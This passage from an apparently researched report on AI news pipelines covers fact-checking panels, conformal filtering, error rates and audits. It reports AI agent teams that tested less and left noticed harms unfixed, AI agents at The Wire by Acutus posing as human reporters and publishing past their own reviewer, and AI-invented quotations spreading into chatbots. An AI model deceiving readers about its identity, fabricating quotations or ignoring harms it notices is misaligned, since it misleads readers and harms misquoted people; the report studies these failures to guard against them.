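Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent treats the others' answers as additional votes. Hearing a correct answer raises an agent's confidence in the right answer, and hearing a wrong one lowers it. These effects cancel out on average, so if the agents all start with 60% confidence in the right answer, their expected confidence is still 60% after any number of rounds. Debate can do better if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, for example because an agent can point to a passage in the minutes.

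Comparisons with equal budgets mostly favour simpler methods over debate. *PACE* (2026) cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which asking one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer did at least as well as debate in 93% of settings. An exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o worked out product details from text and pictures. With ten calls for each method, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and a majority vote reached 86.7%, but debate cost more because it used more text per call.

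### Combining a model with a program

An ordinary program is probably the cheapest independent checker. It makes different mistakes from a model, which might accept a paraphrase because it sounds right but won't miss a number because of a comma. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the model judge and the number-matching program missed the same error in the researcher's notes about as rarely as independent checkers would, although the program had the correct answers.

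A program that matches words can't check whether a quotation is relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the Tribunal with the right evidence removed, leaving only passages about other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposing roles quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365. The program confirmed that the quotation existed, and the auditor accepted it as proof that the claim was false. A larger auditor rejected the same quotation.

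### When no agent takes responsibility

A team of agents can also do worse than one agent because each agent leaves problems to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals in *Aligning AI Teams*. The programming teams had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but it could not do both.

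With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. The other programming task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. Lists from the teams' software contained 3 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than lists from the single agents' software, depending on the model.

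On the sepsis task, the Mythos teams tested the complete system less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The behaviours explained the news results less well, and the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7. The AI model that identified the behaviours in the agents' transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgement.

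Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat and telling every coder to take responsibility didn't reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, but not for every model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

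News pipelines divide work in a similar way. An agent that checks quotations may detect that an article gives the wrong date for a council vote but leave the mistake alone because another agent checks dates. It therefore makes sense to give one agent responsibility for the whole article and the power to hold it.

Srinivasan and colleagues didn't measure whether teams miss false claims, though. Their programming tasks forced agents to choose between conflicting goals, and the news software ranked existing articles instead of writing them. A newsroom has a milder conflict between accuracy and output, so the effect there could be much smaller. On the consulting task, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most other models. A publisher could test its pipeline by planting errors that fall outside each checker's assigned task and counting how often any agent acts on them.

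### One strong model or a panel

A publisher might do better to buy the best single model instead of a panel and spend the rest of the budget on search. In Kohli's tests, the best model scored 84.2% on one collection of text, while the panel of nine scored 77.7%. On the other two collections, the panel was 0.2 points ahead and 2.5 points behind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

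Evidence from tasks that require several facts also favours a single agent over a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of teams the same amount of text for reasoning. The single agents did at least as well unless the researchers badly degraded the material the models worked with. That exception may matter because news searches sometimes return pages with missing text and many menus.

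Better search can help when checkers have the wrong evidence, a problem that more votes can't fix. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) tested a system on claims drawn from 434 statistical tables averaging more than 500,000 rows each. The main problem was finding the right table or rows, and a panel given the wrong rows would have had nothing useful to vote on. Cao and colleagues report that the MERMAID system, in which one main agent alternates between reasoning and searching, scored one to three points higher on three collections than the best earlier system using the same GPT-4o model. They didn't compare it with a panel.

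The case for a single model has a weak point: somebody has to know which model is best. Kohli identified the winner using the correct answers, which a newsroom doesn't have for tomorrow's stories. Size isn't a safe guide either, as Pavlíček and colleagues' results show:

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Larger Qwen model, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
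| Small model, majority of five answers | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 17,244 |
| Small model, overruled by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger model declined to decide much more often than the small one, but 81% of its firm verdicts were correct, compared with 75% for the small model. One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described a pair jailed for throwing bacon at a man but didn't name them, so the larger model refused to confirm the claim, although the annotators had accepted it. A newsroom might prefer the stricter reading, especially for a crime story.

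A panel can also outperform each of its members, as the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did even though they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Most of these comparisons use a majority vote, but a gate can instead recheck any claim the models disagree on. On Kohli's first collection, the panel's majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% when they didn't. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the models disagreed on 68% of the items, so a gate that held every disputed claim would hold most of them.

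A publisher could compare three options on the same budget: one strong model with more searches, two different models, or one model asked several times. It would test each on claims from its own articles that a person has already identified as true or false, then compare miss rates at the same false alarm rate. About 100 false claims would be just enough to distinguish a miss rate of 4% from one of 12%, but not 10% from 12%.

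The missed claims would be as informative as the totals. If the single model usually failed because its search hadn't found the council minutes, a panel reading the same pages would fail too, and the money should go into search. If the search had found the minutes and the model still approved the €420,000 figure, a second checker would have a chance of catching the mistake.

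## Deciding what to publish and measuring the errors that remain

Checkers assess claims one at a time, but an article usually contains many, and one false claim is enough to make it wrong. A miss rate that looks tolerable per claim can therefore leave errors in a large share of published articles.

### From false claims to faulty articles

Suppose a pipeline writes articles with 30 claims each, 2% of the claims are false, and the errors are independent. Each claim has a 98% chance of being true, so the chance that all 30 are true is:

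0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.545

The other 45% of drafts contain at least one error. Shorter articles are less likely to contain one. The original bridge story has about seven claims, and at the same error rate only 13% of stories that length would contain an error. To reduce the figure for 30-claim articles to 5%, only about one claim in 585 could be false.

Suppose a checker has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that 20 of every 1,000 claims are false. The checker flags 16 of the 20 false claims and 49 of the 980 true ones, so only 16 of its 65 flags, about a quarter, are correct. Because true claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, even a 5% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

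A cautious publisher might hold every article that has a flag. Since 93.5% of claims get no flag, the chance that a draft gets through is 0.935³⁰, or about 13%, and the pipeline holds the other 87%. Some of the articles that get through are still wrong. Of the 935 unflagged claims, 931 are true, so the share of published articles with an error is:

1 − (931 ÷ 935)³⁰ ≈ 0.12

The publisher has given up most of its output, and about 12% of what remains still contains an error. A lower false alarm rate saves a lot of articles but hardly changes that 12%:

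| False alarm rate | Flags that are right | Drafts held | Published articles with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 97% | 12.7% |
| 5% | 25% | 87% | 12.1% |
| 2% | 45% | 66% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 62% | 54% | 11.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 38% | 11.5% |

The miss rate affects accuracy much more than the false alarm rate does. If the checker missed 10% of false claims instead of 20%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, about 6% of published articles would still contain errors.

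Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because one bad source can make several claims in the same article false. If half the drafts had no false claims and 4% of the claims in the other half were false, the average would still be 2%, but 35% of drafts would contain an error rather than 45%. The figures that assume independence therefore probably overstate the number of faulty articles and understate how many errors each one contains.

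### What to do with a flagged claim

Holding the article is only one of the options:

| Choice | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The minutes support the vote count, and the flag came from an earlier draft of them | If the flag was right, the error reaches readers |
| Remove the claim | Cut the old traffic figure | What remains may mislead |
| Attribute it | "The contractor expects to reopen the bridge on 12 May" | Readers may still take it as fact |
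| Seek more evidence | Look for a newer traffic count | It takes time, and the second check can be wrong too |
| Hold the article | The story rests on a councillor nobody can find | Accurate news comes late or not at all |
| Exclude the subject | No court reporting | The site loses the accurate stories as well |

Cutting flagged claims lets the gate publish far more articles than holding every article that contains one. Out of 100 drafts, it can publish all 100, of which about 11 contain an error. If it holds flagged articles instead, fewer than two faulty articles reach readers, because it publishes only 13. Cutting removes two claims from each article on average, of which 1.5 are true. It can also create an error that no checker will flag. If the gate removes the second half of the engineer's sentence about the bridge, readers learn only that the bridge is safe to use.

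When a pipeline can't check a claim, it can attribute the claim to a source and check that the source made it. For example, a program can't confirm in April that a bridge will reopen on 12 May, but it can confirm that the contractor's press release gives that date. Attribution works well for forecasts and opinions but badly for accusations, because in many countries a publisher can be liable for repeating a libel even if it names the person who said it.

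A second check also involves a trade-off between holding fewer drafts and publishing fewer errors. Suppose another checker with the same miss and false alarm rates looks only at the flagged claims, makes independent errors, and clears any claim it doesn't flag itself. The share of drafts held falls from 87% to 37%, but the share of published articles with an error rises from 12% to 20%, because the second checker wrongly clears about three of the 16 false claims that the first one caught. A safer rule is to clear a flagged claim only if the new search finds a passage that supports it.

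The right choice depends on how much harm an error would do. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the harm of publishing it if it is false, and V the value readers lose if the pipeline cuts it and it is true. Publishing makes sense when p × L is less than (1 − p) × V, which is the same as:

p < V ÷ (V + L)

If a wrong opening time for an exhibition does four times as much harm as leaving out a correct one, the pipeline can publish the time when the probability of an error is below 20%. If a wrong repair cost is 19 times as harmful as a missing one, the limit is 5%. For a false accusation of fraud, the ratio might be 999, which gives a limit of 0.1%. A person has to choose these ratios in advance, and they should apply to each claim separately, unlike Moj Kraj's score, which applies to the whole article.

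The formula also needs a trustworthy value for p, and models tend to be overconfident about their own verdicts. A publisher could instead estimate p from past articles, using the share of claims at the same confidence level that turned out to be false. That works for a limit of 5%, but for a limit of 0.1% the publisher would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors, which few newsrooms could do for accusations of fraud alone. This is a good argument for excluding the most dangerous subjects, as Redazione Zero does, because the site then doesn't have to prove an accuracy it has no practical way to measure.

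### Dropping claims until a stated error rate is met

Instead of choosing a cut-off by judgement, a publisher can calculate one from past mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this for text written by a language model. Their method, conformal factuality, removes the least certain claims until the chance that any false claim remains is below a chosen limit. With 99 past articles and a limit of 10%, it works like this:

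1. People mark every claim in the 99 articles as true or false.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each article, the program finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims.
4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. In every new article, it removes the claims that score below that cut-off.

The lowest safe cut-off for a new article is unknown. If the article resembles the old ones, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places: below all 99 old cut-offs, between two neighboring ones, or above them all. The chosen cut-off is high enough in 90 of those places, so at least 90% of new articles will contain no false claim. With n past articles and an error limit of α, the program takes the cut-off at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. A limit of 5% therefore requires at least 19 marked articles, and a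 limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but the method then has to remove many more true claims. In the original tests, GPT-4 wrote short biographies, and only about a quarter of them were free of false claims. Filtering raised that to about 80% while keeping roughly half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. These results come from 50 examples of each kind, which Mohri and Hashimoto marked by hand because they had found many errors in the work of crowdsourced raters.

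Stricter targets remove many more claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to systems that search several times before they answer, much as a research agent does. They tested two small models on three collections of 60 questions. Without filtering, 56 to 76% of the answers contained only supported claims. With a target of 95%, the figure rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but the filter kept only 4 to 31% of the claims and left only 10 to 51% of the answers with any claims.

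An empty answer counts as a success here because it contains no false claim. In each of the six combinations of model and questions, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim after filtering. In one combination, only 9.7% of answers had anything left, so between 29% and 43% of the answers a reader would see contained an unsupported claim. The rate was about the same without filtering, so nearly all the improvement in that combination came from emptying answers. A better scoring method would probably keep more claims, since Rehman and Yeh scored them only by their similarity to the retrieved documents.

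A newsroom cares about the share of errors in what it publishes, and there is a minimum price for controlling that. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that any method must hold back:

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

If μ is the error rate before filtering and α is the target rate among published drafts, the pipeline has to hold at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of drafts, even with a perfect checker. For example, if 45.5% of drafts contain an error and the publisher will accept 5%, it has to hold at least (0.455 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 43% of drafts. To hold fewer and still meet the target, the publisher has to write better drafts or correct them. It can estimate this minimum from a small sample before it spends anything on checkers.

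#### When the news changes

Conformal methods assume that past and future articles are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. News often breaks this assumption. Suppose a publisher calibrates its confidence cut-off on articles about council meetings, and then a river floods the town. The pipeline now draws on hurried eyewitness posts instead of meeting minutes, so more of its claims are false at every level of confidence. The old cut-off is now too low, and the method gives no warning.

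Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They chose a cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to text from other models. The share of outputs without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. Changing the writing model in a pipeline could therefore void the guarantee. In another test, they replaced 10 to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored accuracy but left many more outputs empty.

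Kotte found the same weakness when he moved cut-offs from one dataset to another. They missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, and so did versions that adjusted the cut-off as results came in. But adjustment helped when the data changed gradually, reducing violations from 60% to 4% in one test. A monitor that was given the correct answer after each output certified none of the 16 cases. A newsroom could use this kind of monitor only if someone kept checking its articles after publication.

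Some newer methods keep more of the text by guaranteeing a lower level of accuracy. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) lets the guaranteed accuracy vary with the question. On medical questions, according to the paper, this kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. This could backfire for a newsroom, because an article about drug doses may be difficult as well as dangerous if wrong, and the system would then lower the guarantee where the publisher most needs a high one.

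Removing claims also damages the writing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtering often leaves an answer incomplete and that having a model repair the text brings back the risk of fabrication. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) instead describes a method that selects claims that still make sense together. A pipeline that uses a model for the repair has to check the new version from scratch, including the quotations.

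The method still suits a large volume of similar stories from stable sources, such as council votes or company results, if the publisher recalibrates whenever it changes the model or the sources. Producing confidence scores needn't take much computing. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to compare a claim with a text did as well as large ones or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. For quotations, exact matching is simpler and works for any kind of news. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, recommends stating which kind of guarantee covers each part of a system.

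### The Wire by Acutus

A cut-off protects readers only if the pipeline blocks articles that fail it. The Wire by Acutus, the site whose AI agents posed as human reporters, had an automated reviewer that apparently could not block any articles.

The site went online on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including Senate races, pharmacies and AI policy. It had no bylines or named editors, and described its work as independent reporting. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" who offered only written questions. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes a similar email the group received in February. Calvin forwarded his email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies.

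In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reconstructed the site's pipeline from code that it sent to every visitor's browser. An operator entered a topic, background information and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", then clicked a button to generate the draft. An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. Many quotations appeared to come from material already on the web, though at least one professor had answered the site's questions, apparently without knowing that software had asked them.

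A public address on the site also returned each article's internal record. An AI reviewer had scored the drafts out of 100 for style, quotation accuracy and source verification, along with a fourth score labelled only "acutus", and had given a separate verdict on the facts. For most of these categories, the record listed the problems the reviewer had found, the corrections it proposed, and when someone resolved each problem.

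The median time from the first resolved problem to the last was 44 seconds, and the click to publish came a median of 10 seconds later. The site published 42 of the 94 articles while the reviewer's overall status was still "needs_revision".

Someone apparently had to click before an article appeared on the site, but this human checkpoint seems to have been a formality, since checking even one quotation against its source usually takes longer than 44 seconds. The reviewer found problems and recorded a verdict, but the site could publish the article whatever the verdict. The version of Xie and colleagues' system that detected errors but couldn't block them had the same weakness.

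Johnston calls his account a best guess, based on code rather than on what anyone who worked there said. The 44 seconds are counted from when the first problem was resolved, so they leave out any time spent reading the draft beforehand. The "needs_revision" status might also be out of date in some cases, if the reviewer set it before the corrections and never ran again. The records also don't prove that a person, rather than a script, clicked.

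A publisher could easily fix the technical fault by having the publishing program refuse any article without a current pass and require any editor who overrules it to enter a name and a reason. But whoever ran Acutus may not have wanted a working gate. Johnston traces the site to a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, whose president was quoted as a source in one article with no mention of the connection. A claim checker would have passed that quotation, because he probably did say it. Through the firm's client list, Johnston also links the site to a political fund, or super PAC, financed largely by OpenAI's president and an investor in the company. The link to the fund is circumstantial, and both OpenAI and the fund have distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, which adds that Acutus had published nothing new since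 the investigation.

### Measuring the errors that remain

Publishers need to know how many errors get past their gates. Maier's follow-up study showed that they can't learn this from complaints, but there are better ways to measure it.

One way to measure how many errors the checkers miss is to plant some. A publisher takes accurate drafts, changes some of the claims, runs them through a copy of the pipeline that can't publish, and counts how many changes the checkers catch. The publisher can measure the miss rate directly because it knows where every planted error is. If the checkers miss 20 out of 100, the true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%.

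The result applies only to errors like those planted. Catching numbers that a program has raised by 15 to 40%, as in Singh and Pawar's experiment, is a different test from catching swapped digits or an invented councillor. Chen and colleagues produced more realistic false claims by asking a model to turn a true claim into a mistake it might plausibly make. They kept the altered claim only if the model judged that it could have written it. A publisher could also reuse errors from its own past corrections. It should include omissions and misleading quotations, or the test will cover only the errors its checkers are good at catching.

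A person has to audit a random sample of published articles to find out how many mistakes the writing agents make, because planted errors can't show that. The auditor should check every claim against the original sources and call people where necessary. The sample has to be random because the articles that attract complaints are usually the ones with the most readers. If an auditor finds errors in 12 of 100 articles, the true share is probably between 7% and 20%. The auditor should also look at some of the drafts that the gates stopped, because the publisher can't otherwise tell how much accurate news it is throwing away.

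An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share p of all articles contain an error, the chance of finding none in n random articles is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When an audit finds no errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. That is 10% for 30 articles and 1% for 300. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take 3,000 claims with no errors. A site that audits two articles a day would need five months to reach 300. Hiring more auditors would shorten that time, but running the same articles through more AI checkers would not.

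All this assumes that the auditor finds every error in the articles, which nobody does. Two auditors who work separately on the same articles can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors. Her 15 would then be half of the total:

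20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if the auditors share blind spots. Suppose those articles also contain 20 errors copied from mistaken official documents, and both auditors check only against documents. Neither will find any of the 20, so their overlap will stay the same and the formula will still give 30 instead of 50. Two AI auditors would be particularly likely to have this problem because their errors are correlated. It would be better to pair an auditor who reads the documents with a survey of the people named in the articles, like Maier's, because their blind spots differ. The clerk who typed the minutes might know that the council misprinted the cost, while the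 auditor might notice that the article has the wrong date for the previous vote. But if the two methods tend to find quite different errors, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

### Test results and a launch at *The Washington Post*

Measurements help only if someone acts on them. On 10 December 2025, *The Washington Post* launched Your Personal Podcast, an app feature in which two AI voices discuss stories chosen for each listener. A typical episode covers about four of the newspaper's own articles. Bailey Kattleman, the newspaper's head of product, told Chappell (2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*) that one model turns each article into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy. The team had also built a program to score accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging the result was, according to Digiday's *The Washington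 Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*.

Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff noticed several mistakes within 48 hours, including misattributed and invented quotations and comments that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Turning articles into podcasts should be one of the easier tasks for a pipeline, because human journalists had already reported and edited the articles, so the checker always had the right source.

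The company had known the scripts were poor. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that between 68% and 84% of them failed in three rounds of internal tests. The company concluded in its review that more small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended launching the feature anyway, labeled as a work in progress, and promised to work with the newsroom to fix the remaining problems.

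The failure rate measures how often testers judged a script unpublishable, not how often a script contained a factual error. Testers considered more than facts, and they had instructions to fail a script if in doubt. Tani doesn't give the number of scripts or say whether each one covered a single story or a whole episode. If each script covered four stories that failed independently, a 25% failure rate per story would make 68% of scripts fail.

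Even on the most favorable interpretation, though, the testers would not have published most of the output. The tests were reasonable, with several rounds, human judges and a cautious rule for doubtful cases. But nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone had decided beforehand which result would stop the launch. If the newspaper had required, say, 95% of scripts to pass, it would have had to delay the podcast or openly break its own rule. Without a threshold, the team could treat almost any result as a list of things to improve.

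A spokesperson defended the decision by saying that digital products normally go through a public test phase and launch fully only if they succeed with customers. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the newspaper kept publishing the podcasts. Kattleman told Digiday that the team would measure success by how often people came back and how much they used the feature. Those measures would count a podcast with an invented quotation as a success if listeners enjoyed it. The app does advise listeners to check the podcast against the original articles, but this leaves the human check to an audience that chose audio partly to avoid reading.

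### What the EU requires publishers to disclose

In the European Union, a publisher without a human checkpoint has to tell readers that AI wrote the text. Article 50 of the AI Act covers text that a publisher generates with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. (There is also an exception for some uses in law enforcement.)

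The exemption requires both conditions. Salmeri answers for everything on Redazione Zero, but nobody reviews the articles before they appear. He could perhaps argue that a written charter and automatic verifiers amount to editorial control, but publishing openly as an AI newsroom, as he does, is much safer. An outlet whose editor verifies every draft wouldn't need the label.

The Article doesn't specify how thorough a review has to be, so a checkpoint like the one at Acutus, where someone clicks through the warnings in less than a minute, might qualify. Publishers have a reason to use one, since disclosure tends to reduce trust in them. A log showing which sources the reviewer opened and what they changed would help a regulator distinguish real reviews from nominal ones.

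Readers also can't judge accuracy from the label, because it is the same whether a pipeline is careful or careless. A publisher that audits its work could add the result, for example that people checked 300 randomly chosen articles this year and found errors in 12.

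## How published errors spread through other systems and how they are corrected

Once an article is online, other software can pick up its errors within minutes. Search engines index the page, aggregators copy it, other sites rewrite it, and chatbots cite the results. Anyone who later looks up a false claim may then find several pages that agree with it and mistake these copies for independent evidence, a problem called circular confirmation.

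Suppose the bridge story goes out at 9:08 with the wrong repair cost, €420,000.

| Time | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 9:08 | The site publishes the article | A gate that compares the cost with the minutes |
| 9:20 | A search engine indexes the page | A setting that keeps new articles out of search engines for an hour |
| 9:45 | A news aggregator copies the text | A feed that also delivers corrections |
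| 13:30 | An AI-written local site rewrites the story without credit | That site's own check against the minutes |
| Next day | A chatbot gives the cost as €420,000 and cites both copies | Tracing the two pages to their common origin |
| A month later | The first site's research agent looks up the cost, finds three pages that agree, and saves €420,000 as confirmed | A rule that the site's own articles and their copies don't count as evidence |

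The three pages provide no evidence because they all trace back to the pipeline's own mistake, whereas five articles based on one press release at least have one source outside the newsroom. The research agent may not notice this, because the local site didn't credit its source. Dates can help, since any page published after the pipeline's article might derive from it. The agent should count such a page only if it names a different source.

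Newsrooms with human editors also repeat one another's errors. In May 2026, at least eight titles, including *The Telegraph*, *The Sun* and the *New York Post*, fell for a picture of Thai police officers who had supposedly dressed in drag to catch a drug dealer. According to Tobitt, the picture came from a police station's Facebook page, and someone had used AI to add the costumes. Checking these newspapers against one another would not have revealed the error, because they all repeated it.

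### United Airlines, September 2008

On 10 December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* published an article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. On 7 September 2008, the article apparently appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, where a Google News program indexed it. The next morning, an employee of the research firm Income Securities Advisors found it by searching Google for "united bankruptcy 2008", according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008).

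Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what followed from press reports and trading data:

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee sends a summary and a link to Bloomberg's professional service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
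| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes a correction | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The denial came within 23 minutes, which is very fast, but the price had hit bottom 16 minutes earlier, when the company had lost about $1.2 billion of its $1.6 billion market value. The denial was too late to help anyone who had already sold at $3. The price had recovered to about $8 before the denial appeared, so some traders had probably checked the story or at least doubted it.

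Schaper of NPR reported that the research firm insisted the story had carried the date 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said its content was clearly about 2002. The text gave United's share price as 97 cents, but the shares were then trading at about $12. A program that compared the two prices could have stopped the story without knowing its date.

To measure how long the damage lasted, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have been worth if the old article had never resurfaced. They used a simple model of United's returns:

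United = c + a × market + b × airlines + d × oil + error

Each return is measured above a risk-free interest rate. The three factors are the S&P 500 index, which represents the market, an index of airline shares, and the price of crude oil. Before the incident, they explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns.

United's shares closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. After three trading sessions, they were still more than two standard deviations below the model's estimate. They came back to within one standard deviation in the sixth session and matched the estimate on the seventh day. Shares in four other US airlines fell by 26 to 32% at worst and closed 2.5 to 5.3% lower, though the false story wasn't about those airlines. Their shares also took time to recover.

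Carvalho and colleagues looked for a reason the price stayed down but didn't find one. The incident happened a week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, so credit worries might have kept the price low, but adding a measure of banks' health to the model barely changed the result. This is only one event, and the model leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, the price apparently took a week to recover fully, even though the correction had reached nearly everyone who traded the shares. Those traders had money at stake, so they had much more reason to look for a correction than readers of a local news site do.

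### The invented quotation from Nina Jankowicz

In July 2025, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video showing Barack Obama being arrested. *The Economic Times*, an Indian business newspaper, ran a story that quoted Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had led a Biden administration board on the subject. According to the story, she told the newspaper that the video was "political disinformation at its worst", but she had never spoken to the paper. In *Why this Indian newsroom AI story scandal should terrify readers*, Dawes (2025) writes that the quotation was almost certainly a hallucination.

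Jankowicz noticed it herself and posted about it on Bluesky a day after publication. She watched the words spread from *The Economic Times* to MSN and then into chatbots' answers, which presented them as real. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* reports that search engines had indexed the article and that systems that supply information to AI tools had stored it.

The newspaper later removed the quotation but published no correction or apology, according to Dawes. This probably made the error harder to correct elsewhere. An agent that compares the newspaper's current article with a copy on another site will find the quotation only in the copy, and it could easily conclude that the newspaper had merely shortened the article. Denials that Jankowicz said it appear in her post and in articles about the incident, but not in the newspaper that published the quotation. A correction at the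 same web address would have given search engines and chatbots a denial from the original source.

Jankowicz found the quotation because she tracks mentions of her name. Others have found invented quotations the same way. The Tow Center had just built a bot to filter alerts about its work when it learned that a site called Berawang News was quoting its director, Emily Bell, on the launch of Grokipedia. CJR reports that she never said the words. The digital rights group EFF found a bogus quotation attributed to its staff member Eva Galperin on a site called Wander, which didn't answer an email demanding a retraction.

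Few town councillors have alerts for their own names, so they may not notice when an article misquotes them. A pipeline could send everyone it quotes a copy of the words attributed to them when it publishes the article. Agents have trouble getting people to answer questions, but only people who have been misquoted would need to reply.

### Grokipedia

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. The company's model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them.

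Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of the articles in the first days and compared their sources with Wikipedia's. (Triedman also works part-time for an arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia, though not on this study.) They used ratings by Wikipedia's own editors:

| Rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
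|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Most sources on both sites have no rating, and Grokipedia has little reason to follow a rival's list. But scores based on outside experts' ratings gave a similar result. Websites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

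Studies differ on how heavily Grokipedia relies on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among its 100 most-cited, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), since updated with articles collected in September 2026, found that academic work made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Both could be right, because the first result covers only the most-cited websites, while the second covers all citations in a much smaller selection of articles. Trinity College Dublin describes a third study, of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles, in which many pairs were very similar but a substantial subset differed markedly in sourcing and political leaning.

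Grokipedia sometimes cites output from its own model, Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot. One is cited for a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. That conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. The answer ended with a warning that some of the material was speculative, but Grokipedia included the claim without the warning.

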